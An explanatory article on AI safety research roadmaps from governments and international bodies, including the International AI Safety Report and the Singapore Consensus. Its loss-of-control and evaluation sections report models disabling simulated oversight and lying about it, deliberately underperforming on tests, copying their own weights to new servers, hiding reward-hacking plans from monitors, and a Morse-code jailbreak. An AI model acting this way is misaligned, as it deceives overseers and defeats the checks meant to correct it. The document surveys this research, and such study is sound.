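# Government and intergovernmental roadmaps of AI safety research priorities

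## What are government roadmaps for AI safety research, and where did they come from?

A research roadmap is a document that sets out which research problems need work, and sometimes who should do it, by when and with what money. Since 2023, governments and the international groups they support have published a series of roadmaps for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of these concern general-purpose AI: models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as large language models and the agents built on them. (An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with little human oversight.)

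Few of the documents have "roadmap" in their titles, and people use the word for different things. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses "globally aligned research roadmap" for a list of research priorities that came out of a 2025 conference in Singapore. Scientists from rival companies and countries drew up the list, and nobody has to follow it. *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2023), a notice from the law firm Akin Gump, also uses "roadmap" for a US federal spending plan, which was written by the government that would pay for the work.

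The usual argument for governments writing roadmaps, even though companies do so much of the research, is economic. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) is based on the assumption that industry will underinvest in some important research because the results are public goods, which others can use without paying. The international version of the argument is that some safety research is an area of mutual interest, which rival companies or countries can share without losing much competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

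### Four kinds of document

An evidence synthesis reviews what existing studies establish and identifies what they do not. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February 2026. More than thirty independent writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the text. An advisory panel, with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback. The report contains no specific policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. It is not binding and comes with no research budget. It is useful to funders because it identifies evidence gaps, which are things policymakers need to know about AI risk that existing studies do not establish. An evidence gap is not necessarily a research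 priority, because some gaps matter little and nobody knows how to close others.

A consensus list goes further and picks out the most important priorities. The current example is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A steering committee of fourteen and more than 100 conference participants from 13 countries commented on drafts, and the main meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. The text describes itself as "not a policy document", and its writers hope it will inform research funding, which they do not control. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), notes that contributors spoke in their individual capacities, so someone from OpenAI or Japan's safety institute could endorse a priority without committing their employer to it.

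A safety institute is a government body, whatever its official name, that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Its agenda is a plan for its own work. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in research grants. Its agenda doesn't bind companies, universities or other governments, but the institute can assign its own staff to a problem the following week or pay outsiders to work on it. In that respect, this is the most practical of the four kinds of roadmap.

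A national research and development plan covers a whole government. Officials from about a dozen US agencies, including the National Science Foundation, NASA and the National Security Agency, worked on the 2016 plan, in which safety and security was one of seven strategies. The National Science and Technology Council set objectives for the executive branch as a whole and left each agency to pursue them within its own mission, legal powers and budget. Other governments, including China's, put their research directions into broader frameworks that also deal with risks and rules.

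These documents are not fully independent of one another. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sits on the Singapore steering committee and advises the AI Security Institute, whose staff help run the report's secretariat. The Singapore list also draws on the report. A priority's appearance in all three is therefore weaker evidence of wide agreement than it would be if three unconnected panels had chosen it.

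### What the research areas mean

Six terms come up in almost every roadmap. One is "evaluation", a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A common type gives a model software tasks that take a human professional seconds, minutes or hours, and records which ones it completes. Companies and regulators use evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to release, so flaws in the tests affect those decisions. The flaw that worries researchers most at present is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which the testing organisation Apollo Research examined one of Anthropic's Claude models. Because the model remarked so often that it seemed to be in a test, Apollo concluded that the results could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

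Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. Control does not require certainty about alignment, just as a shop that counts its till every night does not have to be certain that its cashier is honest. The AI Security Institute frames its control research this way, asking how to oversee AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned". Alignment and control both aim to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

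The line between control and the other categories is not sharp. Song and colleagues give the example of an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Its category depends on whether one counts the filter as part of the AI system or as something that monitors it.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. If a model can behave well in an evaluation because it has recognised the test, then evidence about its internal workings would be a useful addition to evidence about its behaviour.

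An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall it, and a user can often remove its refusal to help with, say, a cyberattack by training it a little more. Researchers working on open-weight safeguards therefore look for protections that survive such tampering, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

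Societal resilience is society's ability to absorb and recover from AI failures and misuse. Much of the work to build it happens outside AI models, for example patching vulnerable software faster, screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, and setting up channels for reporting incidents.

None of these definitions is official. Song and colleagues acknowledge that different researchers use the same words for different things, and offer their glossary only as a guide to their own text. The inconsistency does little harm in conversation, but it makes it harder to add up how much a government spends on "alignment" or "safety", since two funders may file the same project under different headings.

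### From the 2016 plan to the documents of 2026

The US plan of October 2016 came seven years before the first international summit on AI safety. The federal government revised it in 2019. A presidential order launched a wider American AI Initiative that same year, according to *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. In January 2021, Congress required a strategic plan for AI within two years and an update at least every three years after that, under a provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The government published another version in May 2023. In April 2025, under a new administration, it asked the public how to rewrite the plan, as recorded in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*.

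International roadmaps began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". "Frontier" AI means the most capable models of the day. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament set out two longer-lasting results of the summit: a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, and the first AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

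At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. China did not sign. According to a UK government press release, the signatories would launch an international network and align their work on research, standards and testing. The accompanying Seoul Declaration, also published by the UK government, supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes and research programmes.

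The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. That April, scientists and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore and produced the first Singapore Consensus. The meeting was not part of the summit series, and it brought Chinese and American researchers together again.

The report's second edition came out in February 2026, followed later that month by the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) puts the number of endorsers at more than 90. By either count, the group was about three times the size of the one at Bletchley. The endorsers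 agreed on voluntary principles and initiatives, including one to pool AI research capabilities across borders, but made no concrete commitments.

The second Singapore Consensus followed in July 2026. The White House issued its research priorities for the 2028 budget that same month and a science and technology strategy for national security in August.

### How a priority becomes research, and where it can stall

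Suppose a roadmap lists "tests that still work when a model recognises them" as an urgent problem. For this to lead to research, a government or agency has to set aside money for the subject. A funder then issues a funding call, which is a public invitation to apply for research grants on stated subjects. Researchers apply, and those who win grants eventually publish results. A safety institute can skip some of these steps by giving the problem to its own staff.

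Many priorities stall before any budget decision. An international list comes with no funding, so its supporters have to persuade funders one country at a time. National plans are more closely tied to budgets but still separate from them. The U.S. Code, for example, gives the same committee of agencies one duty to write the strategic plan and another to propose a coordinated budget each year as part of the President's request to Congress. A strategy can also leave decisions to later documents. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) leaves research budget priorities to the July memorandum and promises more detailed strategies for individual technologies. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reported in August that the AI strategy was still to come.

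The July memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), is the most direct example of the budget step. The White House issued it as an annex to a report on the future of American science, so that recommendations and budget guidance came out together (White House, *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, 2026). Even so, it tells agencies to account for the priorities only "as appropriate" in their budget submissions for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, more than fourteen months after the memorandum's date.

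In the equivalent memorandum for fiscal year 2025, issued in August 2023, the White House put "trustworthy" AI first and told agencies to seek money for reducing AI's threats to safety, security and civil rights, according to Axios' *AI tops White House FY2025 R&D priorities* (2023). A new president took office less than four months into that fiscal year. The 2026 memorandum sets a different national mission for AI, which is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

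The legislature then has to approve the money. The Next Web noted that the Pentagon had asked for $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure and that Congress had not approved it. That money was not for safety research, but a request for safety funding would also need Congress's approval. Even a subject that rises on the list of priorities can receive less than before if the total budget shrinks. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the White House's most senior science official said on 22 July 2026, the day after the date of the memorandum, that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

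Funding does not guarantee that the intended research gets done. A funder may word a call so broadly that most of the grants go to related subjects, or too few qualified people may apply. The time research takes is also a problem, and a severe one in AI. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers introduce new tests, developers game them, and models soon score too high for the tests to be informative. A three-year grant to build a better test may produce one suited to models that nobody uses any more.

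Even when research on a listed subject appears, the roadmap may not have caused it. Song and colleagues assembled the first Singapore list partly from agendas that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK institute had already published. Some of that work was under way before anyone called it an international priority, and would have gone ahead without the list.

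## What research gaps does the International AI Safety Report identify?

AI systems change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some existing rules show the danger of acting early, because they use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need extra risk management. Developers have since improved their models by letting them use more computing power each time they answer, so a training threshold may miss models that legislators wanted to cover.

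Some policies ease the dilemma by producing evidence. A government can ask companies to report what went wrong before it has settled how dangerous AI is. China, the European Union and the United States have all called for such measures, including safety disclosures and incident reporting, and have begun to introduce them.

The dilemma also explains how the International AI Safety Report can work as a research agenda without making policy recommendations. The report does not tell governments what to do about open-weight models, for example, but it describes what is not known about them and presents such gaps as a guide for future research. It covers risks at the frontier of AI capabilities partly because they are the least understood. It does not rank the gaps for funders, estimate costs or set deadlines. A gap described in a single sentence might require a decade of work or just one extra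 question in a survey.

### Fifteen passages on missing evidence

Fifteen of the report's sixteen main sections contain a passage headed "Evidence gaps". The exception is the section on technical and institutional challenges, which hardly needs one, since much of it is about what researchers and governments cannot find out. The table gives the main gap in each of the other fifteen. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the writers do not sort the gaps by type, and several would fit under two headings. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks.)

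| Subject of the section | Main evidence missing | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|
| How general-purpose AI is made | How companies build, test and safeguard models, especially those they use only internally | Missing measurements |
| Current capabilities | Whether benchmark scores carry over to real work | Tests that do not predict real use |
| Capabilities by 2030 | When new abilities will appear, and how far AI will speed up AI research | Missing measurements |
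| AI-generated content and crime | How common and how severe fraud, extortion and abuse are | Missing prevalence data |
| Influence and manipulation | How manipulation works, and how strong it is outside the laboratory | Tests that do not predict real use |
| Cyberattacks | What models can do in a real attack, and how many attacks are due to AI | Tests that do not predict real use |
| Biological and chemical risks | How far a model's knowledge raises the chance of an attack | Tests that do not predict real use |
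| Reliability | How agents, and groups of agents, fail in use | Tests that do not predict real use |
| Loss of control | When a model is dangerous enough to require action | Missing thresholds |
| Labour market | Who uses AI at work, and what happens to their jobs | Missing prevalence data |
| Human autonomy | What years of use do to people, and how to measure it | Missing measurements |
| Risk management practices | Whether companies keep their commitments, and whether these reduce risk | Unknown effectiveness of safeguards |
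| Technical safeguards | How well protections hold up against determined attackers | Unknown effectiveness of safeguards |
| Open-weight models | Whether tamper-resistant models stay that way in the real world | Unknown effectiveness of safeguards |
| Societal resilience | Which measures work against AI-related harm | Unknown effectiveness of safeguards |

The most common type of gap is tests that do not predict how models perform in real use. Scores can be too high or too low, so a regulator cannot simply discount them. A model will score too high if its training data included the test questions, and too low if its testers fail to find the right prompts or tools. Outsiders have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than testing before release had found. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition at high-school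 level but solved no challenges in a professional one.

The consequences are probably most serious in biology. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols, but an attacker would also have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out the procedures. Researchers measure how much difference AI makes with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have, say, only the internet. Earlier studies found small effects or none, generally without statistical significance, and their samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. A more recent one found that AI helped substantially, but its participants still worked on proxy tasks, because weapons treaties, national security law and the danger of publishing the results rule out having people try to acquire a biological weapon. More funding would allow larger studies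 but would not remove those limits.

Tests of manipulation have a similar weakness. In one experiment, people's beliefs about trivia answers shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system and by 9 after they talked to another person. Yet AI accounts for only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. One possible reason is that distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and laboratory studies leave out that cost because they provide the audience.

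Basic counts of AI-enabled crime and abuse are missing. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, where an increase can mean more crime or just more reporting. Fraud victims often don't report it because they are embarrassed. Surveys avoid part of this problem. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Asking the same questions every year would show how that figure changes, and this is probably one of the cheapest gaps in the report to close.

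Labour economists also have little data on AI use by occupation, particularly outside the United States. Most studies therefore rely on "exposure", an estimate of how much AI could affect the tasks in a job. Exposure does not measure actual use, so a translator and a lawyer may be equally exposed even if only one of them uses AI.

How far AI will speed up AI research is unknown and hard to measure, though it could affect the pace of progress more than anything else in the report. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress would happen in two within the next few years. Skilled generalist forecasters put the chance at 8%, or 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These forecasts are better evidence of disagreement than of where AI is heading. AI companies already have some of the relevant information, because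 they see every day how much their own researchers rely on AI. A disclosure rule might make that information public where a university grant will not.

Research on human autonomy lacks an agreed definition of autonomy for people working with AI. One study found that three months after a clinic introduced AI support, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6%. Few long-term studies have examined whether such a loss lasts or spreads to other skills.

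Researchers can often show that one safeguard works better than another without being able to show that either is good enough. Removing harmful material from an open-weight model's training data can make the model ten times more resistant to malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, but this doesn't show how the model would fare against a well-funded group with a year to spend on it. In one study, labels doubled the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised, from 10.7% to 21.6%, but people still missed almost four in five.

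There is even less evidence on company practices. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage severe risks, often by committing to add certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability. No standardised external audits exist, so outsiders have little way of checking whether companies follow their frameworks. There is also no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. AI frameworks mostly lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

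### A worked example: loss of control

The missing limits matter most where the harm would be hardest to reverse. According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

Some evidence on ability exists, most of it from laboratories. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. In one experiment, a model copied what the researchers presented as its own code and parameters to new servers. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which would make it harder for them to spread further.

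The evidence on tendencies is harder to interpret. One well-understood problem is that a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Nobody knows whether mistakes like this will become dangerous as models become more capable.

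The report says three things are missing: detailed threat modelling (working out step by step how the harm would come about), a threshold at which governments should require protective measures, and an understanding of how different abilities combine. A made-up example shows why combinations matter. Suppose escaping from a company's servers takes six steps and a model manages each of them 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all six in about 26% of attempts (0.8^6). At 95% per step, the figure rises to about 74%. A modest improvement on each step would nearly triple the success rate of the whole plan, so a threshold based on any single ability could give very little warning.

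A study to fill this gap might start with one scenario, such as an agent with access to its developer's cloud account. Researchers would test each step of an escape separately and then the whole sequence, using several generations of models and varying the agent's permissions. They could then estimate how quickly the overall danger grows as individual abilities improve, and which permissions matter most. In other runs, they would give the agent ordinary work, with no instruction to escape, and count how often it tried to anyway. They would agree with a regulator beforehand on which results should trigger restrictions, since a threshold chosen afterwards is easy to adjust to suit the results.

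Measuring how often a rare behaviour occurs would take a very large number of runs. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. (With no failures, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of runs.) This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which researchers have good reason to doubt because of evaluation awareness.

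### What the loss-of-control judgement rests on

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current AI systems did not pose immediate loss-of-control risks. A model deceiving a user or ignoring an instruction is not enough to establish such a risk, because people may still be able to switch the model off.

The judgement rests partly on how crude the worrying behaviour was. Researchers saw it in particular laboratory settings, where the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Those failures are reassuring only if tests would also reveal more skilful misbehaviour.

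The report gives reasons to doubt that they would. During one evaluation, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included the possibility that the exercise was an alignment test and the idea of deliberately doing badly to get deployed. Evaluators could see this only because they could read the model's reasoning.

Monitoring such reasoning can catch a bad plan early, but developers can easily make the reasoning unreliable as evidence. A model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead the monitor instead. The attempts that researchers caught are therefore weak evidence of how many they missed.

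Opportunity depends on people's decisions as well as on the models. An agent that can set up new cloud computers has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Restricting what an agent may do takes time and money, and competition could push companies to loosen those restrictions. The risk can therefore rise without a new model if someone gives an existing one wider permissions.

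The February judgement was also based on agents losing track of long tasks. According to the report, the best systems of 2025 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person between two and two and a half hours. For an 80% chance of success, the limit was 20 to 30 minutes. The report's headline statement that agents can reliably do some half-hour programming tasks uses the 80% standard.

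Anyone who compared a 50% figure with the half-hour headline figure would see a four- to fivefold improvement that had not happened. Success rates also fell fairly sharply as tasks got longer, and models that completed half of the tasks lasting two and a half hours completed fewer than a quarter of those lasting four.

However, the report says the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. It projects that at the 80% standard, AI could complete projects lasting several hours by 2027 or 2028 and several days by the end of the decade. At the current pace, a half-hour task length would grow to four hours in 21 months, after three doublings. If the doubling time halved, there would be six doublings in the same period, and half an hour would become 32 hours. A government that is reassured by short task lengths would therefore need to keep measuring them.

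AI agents are completing longer tasks in tests, but a gap remains between tests and real use. Bengio and colleagues point out that the tasks behind their figures lacked difficulties of real software work, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. Still, if the trend continues, each generation of models will weaken the argument that AI agents cannot work long enough to be dangerous.

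Experts disagree widely about what this evidence means. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The laboratory results cannot resolve this disagreement because nobody knows how the abilities and tendencies observed would carry over to more capable systems.

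### What changed between the editions

The report's organisers had already concluded that an annual report was too slow. They added two shorter Key Updates, on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The November update covers technical safeguards and risk management, and notes that three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

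The 2026 edition describes the precautions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took against biological and chemical risks. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant danger level, but it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence. This is an example of the evidence dilemma within a single company, and the public still does not know whether the precaution was necessary.

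Most sections of the 2026 edition also have an "Updates" passage on what has changed since January 2025. Judging by these passages, the gap in labour market research has narrowed the most. New national studies from Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment, while other research found falling employment among younger workers in the most exposed occupations. Both findings can be true, because employment can fall in a small group without noticeably changing the national total. Researchers can now study the more specific question of whether AI is reducing employment among these younger workers.

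The research gap on cyberattacks has only partly narrowed. There is now strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI, and in November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. It is still unknown whether AI has increased the overall number or severity of attacks. A rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

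Other gaps have barely narrowed. Researchers still cannot reliably explain why a model produces a particular output. Attempts to get around safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a fairly high rate. The gap in pre-release testing has grown, because models have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in the tests.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition no longer treats them as separate risks. It still mentions electricity, for instance, but as a possible limit on how quickly companies can train larger models. Bengio says in the foreword that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly so that the report would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. The decision is defensible, but a funder who relied on the report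 alone as a research agenda could easily assume that questions about copyright or water use had been answered because the report lists no gaps there.

### What the UN panel added

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). According to the UN's summary, reposted by the website beSpacific as *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*, policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but by the time it is clear, "it may be too late to act on it". This version of the evidence dilemma is more one-sided than Bengio's because it omits the opposite danger, that a government acts early and gets stuck with a bad rule. The panel stresses uncertainty about whether the evidence will arrive while governments can still use it.

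The panel is also firmer about safeguards than Bengio and colleagues, who consider it unclear whether current protections will be effective enough for more capable systems. The panel warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to the United Nations (2026) announcement of its preliminary report. The two positions are compatible, since safeguards can fall behind without anyone knowing how much harm will follow, but they lead to somewhat different research. Funders should pay for better measurements of existing safeguards if the main problem is uncertainty, and put more of the money into inventing new ones if safeguards are already falling behind. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

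## What does the Singapore Consensus ask researchers to work on?

The Singapore Consensus sets out the technical problems that its contributors want solved. The first edition (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) divides the research into three areas: risk assessment, development and control.

Risk assessment means working out how likely and how severe a harm is. The research includes tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of AI's effects on society, and checks on whether a company's procedures would bring a worrying result to its senior managers. Current tests can miss simple flaws. One system consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release.

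Development covers how to build a system that behaves as intended. Engineers first have to specify the behaviour they want, which is difficult because a model may follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose. In one case, a model looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

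Other research in this area aims to build systems that are less powerful in some respect. According to Tegmark and colleagues, risk generally grows with a system's autonomy, its generality and its intelligence within a domain, and a system that lacks one of these is easier to manage. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable at predicting how proteins fold, but it does nothing else and does not act on its own. A robotic lawnmower acts on its own but has little intelligence.

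Besides monitoring, control includes ways to override a system's decisions and switch it off. The hardest problems concern future systems that might resist these measures. One proposal is for weaker but more trustworthy systems to help people supervise stronger ones. In the 2025 edition, control also included tools for tracking AI across society, such as labels for AI-generated content and shared records of incidents.

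### Measurement, access and verification

Tegmark and colleagues want more work on metrology, the science of measurement, because current AI tests are imprecise and often give different results when repeated. A model might do well on a test for deception because it has learned the style of the questions, or it might be honest in the test and deceptive with customers. The test might also measure factual mistakes instead of deception. Methods from the insurance industry can help with harms that have a price, but they can miss harms that arise when several risks interact.

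Better measurement would also let regulators block fewer safe models. Suppose a regulator wants to block any model whose true hacking ability is above 50 on some scale. If the test can be wrong by 20 points in either direction, the regulator has to block every model that scores above 30, including many that are safe. If the error falls to 5 points, the regulator can raise the cut-off to 45.

Secure access for outside testers has to protect both sides. Developers do not want to hand over a model that someone could steal, and testers do not want to reveal their questions, because the developer could train the model to pass. Ideally, testing would be "double-blind", so that the tester never gets direct access to the model's parameters and the developer never learns exactly which tests were run. Secure systems for outside testing are known to be possible, but engineers still have to build efficient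 ones, and researchers have to work out how much access each type of test requires.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification for a shopping agent is that it never spends money without its user's approval. Testers can try thousands of tricks on it, and each one that works reveals a flaw, but even if they all fail, another might work. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can be much stronger. Engineers might prove that the payment software rejects every unapproved order. However, the proof depends on its assumptions, and it doesn't rule out the agent talking its user into approving a bad purchase.

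Tegmark and colleagues hoped that such methods would eventually supply the numerical limits on risk that AI lacks, but acknowledged that the methods could not yet give strong assurances about how frontier models behave. In the meantime, researchers can test safety methods by building a "model organism", a model with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and seeing whether the methods detect the flaw.

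### What changed in July 2026

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the first edition as a "living document" that is open to researchers' views. The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, came out fourteen months later and made societal resilience a fourth research area. They reasoned that incidents of misuse and malfunction had become common enough to show that prevention alone was not working.

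Part of this change is rearrangement, since the 2025 edition already had a paragraph on societal resilience, and the tracking tools it had listed under "control" moved to the new area. The new material is mostly about AI agents that deal with one another online. For example, the Consensus asks researchers to design ways to identify agents, record their reputations and settle disputes between them.

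Bengio and colleagues also identified three groups of problems that the past year's developments had made critical. One is misuse, particularly for cyberattacks, sexual abuse images and biological weapons. New models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them, so the research priorities include faster patching. They also include harder tests of models' hacking ability.

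Another group concerns open-weight models. On common benchmarks, these were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, so a dangerous ability in a closed model could soon appear in an open one. Protections against tampering were still weak. The 2025 edition reported that a few dozen steps of further training could often undo them, and the 2026 edition reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge resist several hundred steps. These figures come from different studies, so they are only a rough sign of progress. Several hundred steps is also not much work for a determined attacker.

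The remaining group concerns models that resist oversight, and companies that use AI to oversee AI. If a developer automates its safety checks, its staff may no longer understand how the checks work. Researchers therefore need ways to verify the AI overseers. They also lack basic statistics, such as how a company divides its research between people and AI, and whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated capabilities research.

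Some subjects received less space in 2026. Metrology, model organisms and corrigibility (designing a system so that it lets authorised people correct it or shut it down) no longer have their own sections, and proposals for systems that are safe by design now take up a short passage in the section on verification. In 2025, interpretability was presented as "uniquely" allowing researchers to assess what goes on inside a model, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how much unique practical value the main techniques have. The summary of key updates at the front covers what gained importance but mentions none of these changes, so a funder who reads only the summary would miss them.

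### How the treatment of evaluation awareness changed

Coverage of evaluation awareness changed a lot between editions. The 2025 edition mentioned it briefly in the part on controlling extremely capable future systems, in a paragraph about the theory of idealised agents. Tegmark and colleagues noted that a system may behave differently if it infers that it is in a simulation, and that researchers had already observed this. Their section on tests warned that developers might game them, but didn't raise the same concern about models.

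In the 2026 version, evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, has its own heading in the section on evaluations. It also appears in the summary, the section on control and the advice for policymakers. It had already become a practical difficulty when Apollo had trouble testing a Claude model. Bengio and colleagues list possible remedies: removing the cues that give a test away, making tests harder to game, watching for suspicious behaviour during a test, and designing controls that future systems would find hard to evade. They also want outside testers to have enough access to detect evaluation awareness and neutralise it.

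The move matters because funders and researchers often specialise. An official drafting a funding call on AI testing would probably have missed the problem in 2025 but would almost certainly notice it in 2026. However, the new text does not define success or set a target for how rarely a model should recognise a test. A simple target could backfire, because a developer who trained a model to stop mentioning tests might get one that still recognises them but no longer reveals it.

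### Seven policy areas

The 2026 edition also regroups the research by the problems officials deal with. The table gives one or two of the directions listed under each problem.

| Policy area | Examples of urgent research |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tools that help defenders find and patch flaws faster |
| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities; limits on acceptable risk |
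| Child safety and image-based abuse | Safeguards that survive changes to an open-weight model |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Cautious real-world trials, expanded in stages as in medicine |
| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Open-weight models | Tests of what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | Tests that still work when a model recognises them; checks on AI overseers |

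More research is not equally useful in every row. Bengio and colleagues consider the science on child safety fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. UNICEF estimated that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. Regulators using existing tools could probably do more about this than funders could with new grants.

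The science on mental health is newer. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect that a version of its GPT-4o model was so flattering that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour. Researchers later found that discussion of emotional dependence on ChatGPT had risen sharply on Reddit nearly six months before major news outlets covered the issue. Monitoring online discussion in this way is cheap and can detect harms that nobody thought to test for.

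### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 edition has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It mostly surveys what companies, standards bodies and governments already do or recommend, and organises these practices under ten principles. To illustrate the principles, suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers.

Three principles apply mainly when engineers design the agent. *Least privilege* means the agent can pay approved suppliers but cannot open the payroll. *Traceable identity* means the bank can tell which agent is making a payment and who authorised it. *Auditability* means investigators can reconstruct what the agent did from records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

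Before and while it introduces the agent, the company needs *validated deployment*, which might mean realistic tests followed by a trial with small payments. *Adversarial resilience* is the ability to withstand attacks, such as an invoice containing hidden instructions. *Multi-agent stability* matters if the suppliers use agents too, because two agents that each work well alone can still repeat and worsen each other's mistakes.

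Once the agent is in regular use, *runtime assurance* means checking that it still behaves as it did when the company approved it, despite the new information it has accumulated. *Interruptibility* lets staff pause or stop it and reverse its actions, using controls it cannot tamper with. *Legibility* means they can understand why it made a payment. *Human oversight* means a person makes certain decisions, such as whether to approve very large payments.

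Bengio and colleagues find that the principles vary in maturity. Governments and companies in several countries already agree closely on least privilege, which computer security experts have long recommended. Methods for groups of agents are much newer. Human oversight is well established as a rule but hard to keep up in practice, because people who see many approval requests start approving them without looking. Asking for approval only for risky or irreversible actions may therefore make oversight more effective.

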